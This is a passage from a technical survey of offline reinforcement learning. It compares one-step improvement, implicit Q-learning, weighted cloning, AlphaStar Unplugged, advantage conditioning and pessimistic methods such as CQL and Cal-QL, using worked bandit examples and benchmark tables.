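Work from 2026 focuses on policies that produce an action in one step. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns short movements from noise towards an action and repeatedly joins them into longer ones, until a single step covers the whole path. CoDrift, by Ni and colleagues, moves each generated action towards the logged one, away from other generated actions, and in the direction that raises the critic's value. The log usually has only one action per state, so CoDrift also compares generated and logged actions pooled over many states. Pooling raised the success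 rate on four tasks by an average of 6.8 percentage points.

The table gives some of the scores Ni and colleagues report, with results for the older methods taken from earlier papers. Scores are success rates, except for the robot hand, where 100 is expert performance. ReBRAC uses a simple policy with a squared-error penalty. IDQL selects among samples from a diffusion model.

| Tasks | Data from | Cloning | ReBRAC | IDQL | Flow Q-Learning | CoDrift |
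|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, giant maze | Programs | 0 | 26 | 0 | 9 | 46 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Programs | 2 | 22 | 1 | 58 | 83 |
| Moving two cubes | Programs | 2 | 12 | 15 | 29 | 49 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | Programs | 0 | 14 | 29 | 17 | 22 |
| Ant robot, older mazes | Programs | 17 | 78 | 79 | 84 | 73 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | Partly people | 48 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 50 |

The newer policies do much better on several of the program-made logs. On the robot hand, the only row with human demonstrations, ReBRAC's simpler policy scores highest and CoDrift is only two points above cloning. That row averages human and program-made logs, so it doesn't isolate how each method did on the human ones, but it suggests that a more expressive policy is not enough to improve on human demonstrations. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the range of behaviour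 in Flow Q-Learning's fast policy to the cloned flow model that guides it. With only a few dozen demonstrations of a difficult task, that model may be poor, and the fast policy will then copy its mistakes.

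## Improving on the behaviour policy's own value function

Methods that restrict the policy to supported actions still build their training targets from a new policy, so they need values for actions that the people may not have taken next. An alternative is to estimate only how well the people's own policy does. The target then uses the action a′ that the person in the log took in the next state:

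r + γQ(s′, a′)

This is the SARSA target, named after the five items it needs (state, action, reward, state, action). It contains no maximum over actions and requires no model of the people's behaviour. The fitted function approximates Q^μ(s, a), the Q-function of the people's policy. An algorithm can then improve on that policy in a single round by shifting it towards actions with a high Q^μ.

For the log of 1,000 decisions, this target would pass back people's average success rate, 0.511, instead of the 0.80 from ordinary Q-learning. But a greedy improvement step would still choose C.

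### One step against many

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one improvement step with two forms of repeated improvement, using the same code and KL penalty. The one-step version fits Q^μ and improves the policy once. The multi-step version does the same, then evaluates the improved policy, improves it again, and repeats. The third version is an ordinary actor-critic method, which alternates small updates to the critic and the policy. A score of 100 is expert performance.

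| Task and log | One step | Several full steps | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

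One step of policy improvement did clearly better on the mediocre data and worse on the random data. It was also less sensitive to the penalty's strength, which matters to anyone who cannot test policies. Brandfonbrener and colleagues themselves tried six strengths for each method and chose among them by running the resulting policies.

One explanation for the failure of repeated improvement treats the critic's errors as if they were rewards. Suppose the critic makes the same error ε(s, a) whichever policy it evaluates, because the error comes from the data. Its estimate is the true Q^π plus the expected discounted sum of the errors at the state-action pairs π visits. Each round of improvement finds a policy that accumulates more of these errors, and such a policy usually lies further from the data, where the errors are larger.

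New critics trained on separate data from the same behaviour policy did not share the upward bias, although their squared error still tended to grow as the learned policy moved away from the data. So distribution shift makes evaluation inaccurate, and reusing the same data in every round also biases it upward.

A small grid world shows how easily noise can make a bad state look good. One state always gives a reward of 1, and many others give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A bad state visited once looks better than the good one about 7 per cent of the time, so among 30 such states there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does. In this grid, the policy after one step of policy improvement performed best. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues changed the behaviour policy so that it covered the noisy states better and carried less of the good state's reward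 back to other states, several steps performed much better than one.

Logs of competent people probably resemble the mediocre and expert data more than the random data, so it is sensible to try one step of policy improvement first. However, programs generated nearly all of the data in all three categories.

### R-BVE

With a short list of actions, the improvement step can wait until deployment. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, fit Q^μ with the SARSA target and then simply take the action with the highest value. That maximum ranges over all actions, including ones nobody took, so their method, R-BVE, adds a ranking penalty during training. For a logged action a, the penalty is

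w · Σ max(Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) + ν, 0)²

where the sum runs over the other actions b. It is zero only if every other action's value is at least ν below that of the logged one. The weight w grows exponentially with the return that followed, so actions from successful episodes count for more.

On the bandit log, with the paper's settings, the penalty lowers C's estimate from 0.80 to about 0.60 and B's from 0.60 to 0.59, so C still ranks narrowly first. Doubling the penalty's coefficient puts B first. A very large coefficient would put A first, because the penalty favours frequently chosen actions and people chose A most often. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the weight w only partly removes it.

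On Atari, R-BVE outperformed BCQ, CQL and the other offline methods in the comparison. Without the ranking penalty, fitting Q^μ did about as well as double DQN on the full logs and considerably better on small subsets, where double DQN severely overestimated values. The penalty improved performance more than any other component.

Another experiment varied coverage in a three-dimensional navigation task. Cloning did best on data from an expert program. When a quarter of the logged actions were random, cloning did much worse, while R-BVE did about as well as cloning had on the clean data. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the noise in a way simulates human demonstrations. That seems doubtful, because the random actions improved coverage by being spread evenly over all the options, and people's mistakes seldom are.

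### Weighted cloning

With continuous actions, the improved policy has to be a trained network. The KL-regularised solution multiplies people's action probabilities by an exponential of the estimated value, and a network can learn to match that target policy by maximising the expected log-probability of its actions. Sampling from the target would require a model of μ. However, an average over the target policy equals a weighted average over people's actions, and the log already contains those. The objective becomes

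Σ exp(A(sᵢ, aᵢ)/α) · log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where A is the advantage and the sum runs over the log. This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each decision, and μ̂ has dropped out. The normalising constant of each state has dropped out too, which does not change the best policy for a flexible network but gives states with large weights more influence on a limited one.

Peng and colleagues named this approach advantage-weighted regression (AWR) in 2019. Critic-regularised regression (CRR), from 2020, computes the advantage with a learned Q-function. It also has a binary form, which copies actions with a positive advantage and ignores the rest. The weighting works with one improvement step or many. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), CRR differs from the one-step method mainly in that the one-step method evaluates only the behaviour policy.

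The exponential and binary forms produce very different policies from the bandit log. The advantages are −0.011 for A, 0.089 for B and 0.289 for C. With α = 0.1, the exponential form gives each A decision a weight of 0.9, each B decision 2.4 and each C decision 18. The result is the KL-regularised policy, which has a true success rate of 0.513. The binary form drops A and copies B and C in the proportions people used, 95 to 5, for a true success rate of 0.59. It does better because it weights B and C decisions equally, so C's inflated advantage gives C no extra weight. It would fail if B's recorded success rate fell below the average, which would happen in about 3 per cent of logs of this size.

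Weighted cloning with a simple model has the same problems as ordinary cloning with one. In the obstacle example, if both routes work equally well, their weights are equal and the mean of a single Gaussian still points at the obstacle.

### What one step misses

Q^μ is the expected return when people's usual behaviour follows the chosen action. Suppose an operator can grip the drinks can from above, which leads to success half the time, or from the side. After a side grip, one way of placing the can always works and another always fails, but operators choose the working placement only 20 per cent of the time. Ignoring discounting, the side grip has a Q^μ of 0.2, so a policy improved by one step grips the can from above and succeeds half the time.

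The same step also learns the right placement after a side grip. A second evaluation would therefore value the side grip at 1, and a second improvement would choose it. The log contains every action this better policy needs, but a single step cannot find the policy. However, the operators' 20 per cent may have succeeded by luck, in which case the second step would base the side grip's value on that luck.

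### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, proposed a way to repeat the improvement without ever evaluating an action outside the log. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) changes how the value of a state summarises the logged actions. Ordinary squared error would make V(s) their average Q-value. IQL uses the expectile loss, which weights errors by their sign:

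L(u) = τu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)u² if u < 0, where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With τ = 0.9, an action better than V(s) pulls nine times as hard as an equally distant worse one. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the condition that V must satisfy:

τ · Σ μ̂(a)(Q(a) − V) over better actions = (1 − τ) · Σ μ̂(a)(V − Q(a)) over worse actions

Here μ̂(a) is the observed frequency, which the algorithm never has to estimate separately because it averages over logged decisions. For the bandit log with τ = 0.9, V lies between 0.50 and 0.60, so B and C are the better actions:

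0.9 × [0.095(0.60 − V) + 0.005(0.80 − V)] = 0.1 × 0.900(V − 0.50)

The solution is V = 0.555. At τ = 0.99, V rises above B's value, only C remains on the left, and the solution is about 0.606.

| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.606 | 0.752 | 0.80 |

At τ = 0.5, IQL evaluates the people's own policy. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum over every action in the log, which here comes from C's lucky record. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that in this limit IQL finds the best values achievable with supported actions. The theorem applies to exact values, but with five trials of C the limit produces the familiar overestimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and guarding against noise in finite samples.

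For the side grip, the value after gripping is 0.37 at τ = 0.7 and 0.69 at τ = 0.9. The grip from above is worth 0.5, so IQL ranks the side grip higher only if τ exceeds 0.8. If τ is set too low, IQL can miss the same improvement that a single step of policy improvement misses.

IQL trains a separate Q-function by ordinary squared error towards r + γV(s′), which averages over next states. If the expectile were instead applied directly to the outcomes in the bandit log, τ = 0.9 would give a value of 0.90, because every lucky success would count as evidence of a better action. After training the values, IQL extracts a policy by weighted cloning, and this policy does not affect the values.

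Kostrikov and colleagues compared one-step values with IQL's in a U-shaped maze, using one optimal recording and 99 random ones. The one-step values shrank so quickly with distance from the goal that noise dominated them, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL's values were close to optimal. The table shows averages of the scores they report on benchmark logs.

| Tasks | Cloning | One step | CQL | IQL |
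|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion logs | 51.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| Ant robot, two small-maze logs | 50.1 | 62.5 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Ant robot, four larger-maze logs | 0.0 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 57.1 |

One step of policy improvement is enough on the locomotion logs, which contain many nearly optimal episodes. It fails almost completely on the larger mazes, whose logs contain few or none, because a policy there must join parts of different recordings. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. Someone with only a log would have to choose τ by judgement.

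The results on human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand are much less striking. IQL scored 71.5 on the pen task against 63.9 for cloning, and both scored below 5 on the other three tasks. In the ReBRAC comparison, cloning scored 34.4 on the pen task. That gap between papers is far larger than IQL's gain over cloning, though different benchmark versions may explain some of it.

Another way to repeat the improvement is to train a chain of policies, each held close to the one before it. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, divided the total strength of TD3+BC's improvement among four policies. With moderately weak penalties, the chain averaged 79.9 on nine locomotion logs, compared with 41.9 for ordinary TD3+BC. With strong penalties, the averages were close, at 69.1 for the chain and 66.6 for TD3+BC.

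The repetition itself probably contributes little to the gain. A control that kept each later policy close to the first one, rather than to the one before it, did about as well on average. In the chain, the first policy supplies the actions for the critic's targets. It takes only a quarter of the total step, so those actions stay closer to the log. Choi and colleagues also ran chains with IQL's critic, whose targets do not depend on any policy. Extra policies helped on one Hopper log, but on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, longer chains collapsed at a setting where a single round of weighted cloning still did well.

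### AlphaStar Unplugged

The largest test of these ideas on human decisions uses StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 1.4 million recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent of the rankings. Each game gives one episode per player, for a total of 2.8 million episodes and more than 30 years of play. The reward, given only at the end of the game, is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

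An action has seven parts, including the command, the units that carry it out, the target and the delay before the next action. Each step has about 10²⁶ possible actions, compared with 18 in Atari, so even this log covers almost none of them.

All the successful agents began with behaviour cloning. An autoregressive network learned to predict each action from the situation and the player's rating, and at deployment the researchers set the rating to its maximum. A value function V^μ learned to predict the final result from the current state, and got the result's sign right in 72 per cent of steps.

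The offline actor-critic agent started as a copy of the cloned policy μ̂. In its simplest form, the update raises or lowers the log-probability of each logged action in proportion to

[π(a|s)/μ̂(a|s)] · [r + γV^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)]

The second bracket estimates the advantage from what happened next in the game, so the agent never needs a value for an action that nobody took. The first bracket is the importance ratio, with the cloned policy in the denominator because nobody knows the players' true probabilities. The ratio equals 1 at the start of training. Mathieu and colleagues also capped it at 1, so an action whose probability μ̂ underestimates cannot receive a very large weight. This makes the method less sensitive to errors in μ̂ than off-policy evaluation is. They trained only the command and the delay this way and used the cloned policy for the rest of the action.

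Standard actor-critic methods use the learned policy's own value, V^π, and update it during training. With V^π as the critic, the win rate rose at first and then fell, while the importance ratios dropped quickly as the policy moved away from the players'. With the behaviour policy's value, V^μ, as a fixed critic, the win rate stayed high. Stopping early would have avoided the decline with V^π, but knowing when to stop requires playing games, which the benchmark's rules do not allow during training.

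The table gives Elo ratings, which predict match results from the difference between two players' ratings, and win rates against the strongest built-in bot that does not cheat.

| Agent | Elo | Wins against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning plus search during play | 1578 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic, adjusted weights | 1563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | 1485 | 95% |
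| Cloning | 1380 | 88% |
| Built-in bot | 1000 | 50% |
| AlphaStar, with online training | 2968 | 100% |

The actor-critic agent leads cloning by 168 points, which corresponds to winning about 72 per cent of games between them. Fine-tuned cloning gains 105 of those points without a critic, by training a little longer on games that very strong players won. Against that baseline, the actor-critic agent would win about 59 per cent of games, a modest gain. Online AlphaStar is far ahead of everything else, though it trained separate networks for the game's three factions and used several orders of magnitude more computing power.

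The top-rated agent improves on the cloned policy during play by sampling up to 20 actions from it, simulating their consequences with a learned model and judging them with V^μ. When Mathieu and colleagues used the same search to produce training targets, the policy collapsed to a few overrated actions. They also trained a new policy on the actions that search had chosen. Applying search to this new policy did worse than either one round of search or the new policy alone.

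Offline Q-learning won 0 per cent of its games against the bot, even though it only had to estimate the value of the command. Double Q-learning did not help. CRR, BCQ and R-BVE won 83 to 84 per cent, the same as cloning did before some tuning of its randomness, and AWR was no better. R-BVE also takes only one improvement step, so taking a single step does not guarantee a gain. Mathieu and colleagues point out that there are far fewer states than state-action pairs, which makes a state value easier to learn. This plausibly explains the actor-critic agent's success, but they did not test it in isolation, and they concede that they may have missed changes that would have made the other methods work.

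They also tested whether it is better to copy only the best players.

| Games used for cloning | Episodes | Wins against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Ratings above 6,000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Ratings above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Ratings above 3,500, then wins above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Filtering by skill hurts when it leaves too few games, but it helps as a second stage of training. Training on a random tenth of the full log worked nearly as well as training on all of it, so the smallest filtered sets are probably well below the size at which quantity starts to matter. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

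In another experiment, the cloning network took the result of the game as an input, which was set to a win at deployment. The input seemed to have no effect on the network's play. A win depends heavily on the opponent, and even a game between two weak players has a winner, so the final result reveals little about any one decision.

### Advantage conditioning in π*0.6

The advantage is a more specific label because it compares what followed an action with what people usually achieved from the same position. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it as an input to a large robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

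A separate value network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. It was trained on the actual outcomes in the log, without bootstrapping, so it estimates the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour. If it predicts 400 remaining steps at one moment and 330 after another 50 steps, the robot is 20 steps further along than expected, so the actions in between have an advantage of 20.

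The researchers turned this number into a label by setting a threshold for each task so that about 30 per cent of the demonstration data counted as positive. They added the label to the model's input as the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on every action by supervised learning, and at deployment it always receives the positive label. In effect, it samples from μ(a | s, positive), the distribution of actions people took when the advantage was above the threshold. The researchers left the label out 30 per cent of the time during training, so the model also learned μ(a | s) and could exaggerate the difference between the two distributions.

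This resembles binary CRR, except that it keeps bad actions in the training data and gives them their own label. Amin and colleagues chose this method because weighted cloning gives little or no weight to much of the data, and because policy-gradient methods need action probabilities that flow models do not readily provide.

The label works better when the advantage estimate is less noisy. During pre-training, the researchers calculated the advantage by subtracting the predicted value from the return over the rest of the episode. In the bandit log, this calculation would label every success positive, and the conditioned policy would choose A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. Its true success rate would be 0.510, compared with 0.509 for copying. The binary filter reached 0.59 because it used each action's average over many trials. For later training, the researchers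 looked only 50 steps ahead, which reduces the noise but relies more on the value network.

Only the early stages of this work use offline RL. The model trained first on demonstrations with advantage labels, then on demonstrations of the target task with every label set to positive. The second stage is ordinary behaviour cloning. Amin and colleagues report that this combination outperformed the standard method without advantage labels.

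The robots then collected new data by attempting the tasks themselves. People scored the attempts and sometimes took over to correct a mistake, and the researchers retrained the value network and the policy on all the data so far. Each round of training used a fixed log, but the log grew between rounds, so the researchers could observe and correct the policy's mistakes. They labelled every human correction positive, whatever the value network predicted.

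Most of the main gains came after this collection began. When folding varied laundry and making espresso, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the model trained only on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. Two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50 per cent. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. In a stricter test that required a shirt's collar to end up facing upwards, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97 per cent.

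Amin and colleagues also used AWR to train a policy on the same data as the final laundry model. This policy succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the final model. The data included the robots' own good and bad attempts, and keeping the bad actions should help most with data of this kind. The advantage over weighted cloning could be smaller on a log of human demonstrations alone.

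## Lowering value estimates where data are thin

An algorithm can also leave the policy free to choose any action and correct the value estimates instead. Pessimism lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, so the policy takes a rarely tried action only if that action's logged results are very good.

For the log of 1,000 decisions, a simple penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times people chose the action. This is twice the largest possible standard error of a success rate from n trials.

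| Action | Times chosen | Logged success rate | Penalty | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| B | 95 | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.497 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.447 | 0.353 |

The policy now correctly picks B. It would still pick C if C had succeeded in all five trials, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. With 20 such rare actions, the chance that at least one scores above B in this way is about 19 per cent, so formal versions increase the penalty with the number of actions.

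### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose the penalty Γ(a) is at least as large as the error in each estimate. If b is the action with the highest lowered estimate and a* is the best action, then

Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − Γ(b) ≥ Q̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The middle step holds because b has the highest lowered estimate, and the other two follow from the limit on the errors. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), or about 0.21 in the example. This bound does not include C's penalty, so having little data on a bad action does not raise it.

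Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this argument to sequences of decisions. Their pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts Γ, clips the result to the possible range and takes the action with the highest value. If Γ covers the errors everywhere, the loss is at most

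2 · Σₜ E[Γₜ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The bound adds up over steps, so an uncertainty of 0.01 at each of 50 steps already gives 1, the highest return in the drinks-can task.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) expresses the loss in terms of C*, the concentrability for the best policy alone, which is 10 in the example. With N decisions and a single state, the loss is of order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms. In problems with several states, it shrinks faster, as 1/N, when the people almost always act optimally.

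These guarantees suit logs of competent people, who often choose good actions, so the penalties on those actions are small. Plain maximisation can do badly even on such logs. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which people choose the best action at least 91 per cent of the time, yet picking the action with the highest success rate still loses almost 0.3 on average.

The guarantee is much weaker when people seldom tried the best option. If they had chosen B fewer than 57 times, with the same success rate, the 1/√n penalty would have ranked A first.

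Jin and colleagues allow the logged actions to come from anyone, including people who change their habits. But they assume that the reward and the next state depend only on the recorded state and action. If a doctor reacted to an unrecorded symptom that also affected the outcome, the treatment's estimated value can be wrong no matter how often the treatment appears in the log, and a penalty based on counts will be too small.

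### Conservative Q-learning

Counts are of little use when states rarely repeat. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives an action with no data the same penalty as one tried once, and in a continuous problem nearly every action would receive that penalty. Jin and colleagues also derive a penalty from known features of states and actions, but it requires rewards and transitions to be linear in those features.

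Conservative Q-learning (CQL) avoids measuring uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error, so the critic minimises

α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_log[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The first average is over actions that the learned policy proposes in logged states, and the second is over the actions people took there. Minimising the difference lowers the values of the proposed actions and raises those of the logged ones. Setting the derivative for one action to zero gives

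α · (π(a|s) − μ̂(a|s)) + μ̂(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − target) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/μ̂(a|s) − 1)

The penalty is α(π/μ̂ − 1), where the importance ratio π/μ̂ is how often the policy takes an action divided by how often people took it in the log. An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than people did, and gains up to α if the policy takes it less often. The algorithm never has to estimate μ̂, because μ̂ enters only through averages over the log.

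Averaging these values over the learned policy's own actions lowers its estimated value by

α · (Σₐ π(a|s)²/μ̂(a|s) − 1)

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the bracket is the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies, which is never negative. CQL therefore gives a lower bound on the learned policy's expected value in each logged state, but not on the values of individual actions. With a finite log, the bound also requires α to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh sampling error.

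The table shows the policy with the highest CQL value in the bandit log for several settings of α.

| α | A | B | C | CQL's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.801 | 0.180 | 0.019 | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.518 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.544 |
| 0.0055 | 0 | 0.864 | 0.136 | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.649 | 0.495 |

At α = 0.01, CQL values the three actions at 0.51, 0.56 and 0.66. C's value is still far above its true 0.40, but the average over the policy is just below the true average. The bound fails badly at α = 0.001, where the penalty is too small to offset the error in C. It also fails slightly at α = 0.05, because the policy is so close to the people's that the penalty almost vanishes, while a small error in the people's average remains.

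The best true value, 0.573, is well above the 0.513 available with a KL penalty. Always choosing C has a χ² divergence of 199, about 21 times that of always choosing B, but its KL divergence is only about twice as large, so a KL penalty separates the two less well. However, CQL's value estimate keeps rising as α falls, so it can't be used to choose α.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a version without the term that raises the value estimates of logged actions. It gives a lower bound on the value of every action, but its estimates are much lower. On a log from a mediocre Hopper policy, it underestimated the learned policy's return by 157, compared with 7 for the full method.

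CQL did best on logs that combined several policies. On a mixture of random and expert Hopper data, it scored 110.5, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 11.1. CQL is still used as a starting point in late 2026, for example in *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for continuing training online after offline training.

### Ensembles and their cost

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several critics and lower an action's value when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues compute a pessimistic estimate, the mean of two critics' values minus β times half the gap between them. During training, they shift the policy's actions in the direction that raises this estimate. With their setting of β = 1, the estimate equals the lower of the two values. Using two critics adds little computation because most actor-critic methods already train two. An ensemble of 20 needs roughly ten times as much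 computation for the critics.

Kumar and colleagues used three Hopper logs to compare the values predicted by such ensembles with the returns the resulting policies earned. A positive difference between predicted value and return is an overestimate.

| Log | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
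| Mediocre | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Adding more critics greatly reduced the error, but the value estimates were still useless. This is strong evidence against relying on the critics' minimum alone, though it doesn't rule out ensembles with a larger penalty or different training.

Disagreement can also fail to show that data are thin. Suppose C had succeeded in all five trials, and each critic learned from a different random resample of the log. Every critic whose resample included C would value it at 1.0, so the disagreement among them would be zero. The count penalty would still subtract 0.447. Neural networks, such as TD3's two critics, can also agree misleadingly far from the data. Kumar and colleagues make the related objection that offline RL needs more accurate uncertainty estimates than the usual techniques provide.

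### Penalising both the policy and the values

Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, combine two penalties in a method called CDC. For each logged action a, the critic's penalty compares its value with the highest value among N actions sampled from the learned policy:

η · max(max over sampled b of Q(s, b) − Q(s, a), 0)²

If the logged action is A and the best sampled action is C, the squared term is (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09. Each update then pushes C's value down and A's value up in proportion to the gap. Unlike in CQL, an overestimated action incurs no penalty if its value is still below the logged action's, since the error would not change the decision.

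The actor's penalty, KL(μ ‖ π), needs only the logged actions, so neither penalty requires a model of people's behaviour. If people have two different habits, a single Gaussian policy will be drawn towards the average of the two, as with TD3+BC.

Fakoor and colleagues report that their method compares favourably with leading methods on 32 simulated control tasks. They recommend a large η when the behaviour policy was good or the log covers few of the possible actions. Both conditions are likely to hold when the log records skilled people, but a large η also makes it harder to improve on what those people did.

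### When the penalty is too heavy

If the penalty is very large, a pessimistic method copies what people did most often. With a penalty of c/√n in the bandit example, the method selects B only when c is between about 0.58 and 1.44. It selects C when c is smaller and A, the most common action in the log, when c is larger. Rashidinejad and colleagues' theorem for this kind of problem uses a penalty with c ≈ 2.1 here, so the method selects A. A penalty large enough to be safe in the worst case can therefore be too large for a particular log.

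CQL can also reverse the order of two well-supported actions. Its practical version replaces the average over the learned policy with a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp Q(s, a). On the bandit log, this version ranks B first for α between about 0.003 and 0.026. Above that range, it ranks A first, although B's record of 95 trials is good evidence that B is better. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) describes CQL's performance as highly sensitive to α.

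The ranking problem is worse when people often chose badly. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, object that CQL favours logged actions over all others, whether they led to success or failure. The ordinary squared error can still separate good logged actions from bad ones, but the penalty makes this harder. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL did worse on mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated robots as the share of random data grew.

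One reply is to stop the penalty before values become implausibly low. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, replace Q(s, a) in CQL's first average with

max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))

V^μ is the value of the policy people followed in the log, usually estimated from the logged returns. Once the value of a proposed action falls below V^μ, the penalty no longer lowers it. In the bandit log, V^μ is about 0.511, so C's value would stop falling there, which is still below B's value.

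Cal-QL's main benefit appears when learning continues online. If CQL's values are far too low, a poor new action can return more than the critic predicts for a good old one, and the policy switches to it. Over 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 after offline training to 90 after online training, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. The similar offline scores give little reason to expect Cal-QL to learn a better policy from the log alone. Calibration helped most with narrow data, where CQL's values were also furthest below the true returns.

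Kim and Oh rely less on the learned policy's value estimates. Their method, CPQL, builds targets from rewards over many logged steps, and its values converge to those of a mixed policy that, at each step, acts as the people in the logs did with probability λ and follows the learned policy otherwise. This lets less overestimation into the targets, so a milder penalty is enough. Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the people, up to sampling error, and report good results over a wide range of penalties.

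But the mixture can rank a better plan below a worse one. In the drinks-can example, a side grip always leads to success if the right placement follows, but operators choose that placement 20 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.7, the side grip is worth 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, less than the 0.5 for gripping from above. The side grip ranks first only if λ is below 0.625.

Choi and Xu add a ranking loss that distinguishes successful from failed episodes. It ranks an action from a successful episode highest, followed by slightly altered versions of it, strongly altered versions, and random actions. An action from a failed episode only has to rank above random ones. After offline and online training on three simulated manipulation tasks, the method's success rate was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. The logs held the robot's own attempts, and about 80 per cent of those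 on the two harder tasks failed, so the gain may be smaller on demonstrations that nearly all succeeded.

Another option is to generate extra data. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, train a model of the environment and keep only simulated transitions that pass several uncertainty checks. Their method averaged 23.0 on random logs, above ReBRAC's 18.7, but 102.4 on expert logs, below ReBRAC's 106.1. The gain on random logs is weaker evidence for the method because they trained the simulator on expert and mediocre data as well as random data.

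Ni and colleagues question whether to lower value estimates where data are thin if a policy will keep learning after deployment. An action that offline training has almost eliminated may be hard to recover, even if later experience would have shown it to be good. This is a reason to keep some uncertain actions available when someone can safely test them. It is a weaker reason when the policy has to work without further learning.

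### What each approach needs to know about people's behaviour

Pessimism and policy constraints are closely related. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximising CQL's value is equivalent to maximising return in the environment implied by the log, minus a penalty on the χ² divergence between the learned policy and the policy that generated the log. In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in what an algorithm has to estimate.

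| Approach | What it needs from μ | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ μ̂) penalty | Probabilities of the actions the policy proposes | A poor μ̂ permits unsupported actions or forbids real habits |
| Sampling from μ̂ | Realistic samples | The model invents actions or omits them |
| Squared-error penalty | Logged actions | The policy moves towards the average of several habits |
| Count penalty | How often people took each action in each state | States rarely repeat |
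| Ensemble penalty | No explicit model | Critics agree on a wrong value |
| CQL | Logged actions | Common bad actions gain value, and α is hard to set |

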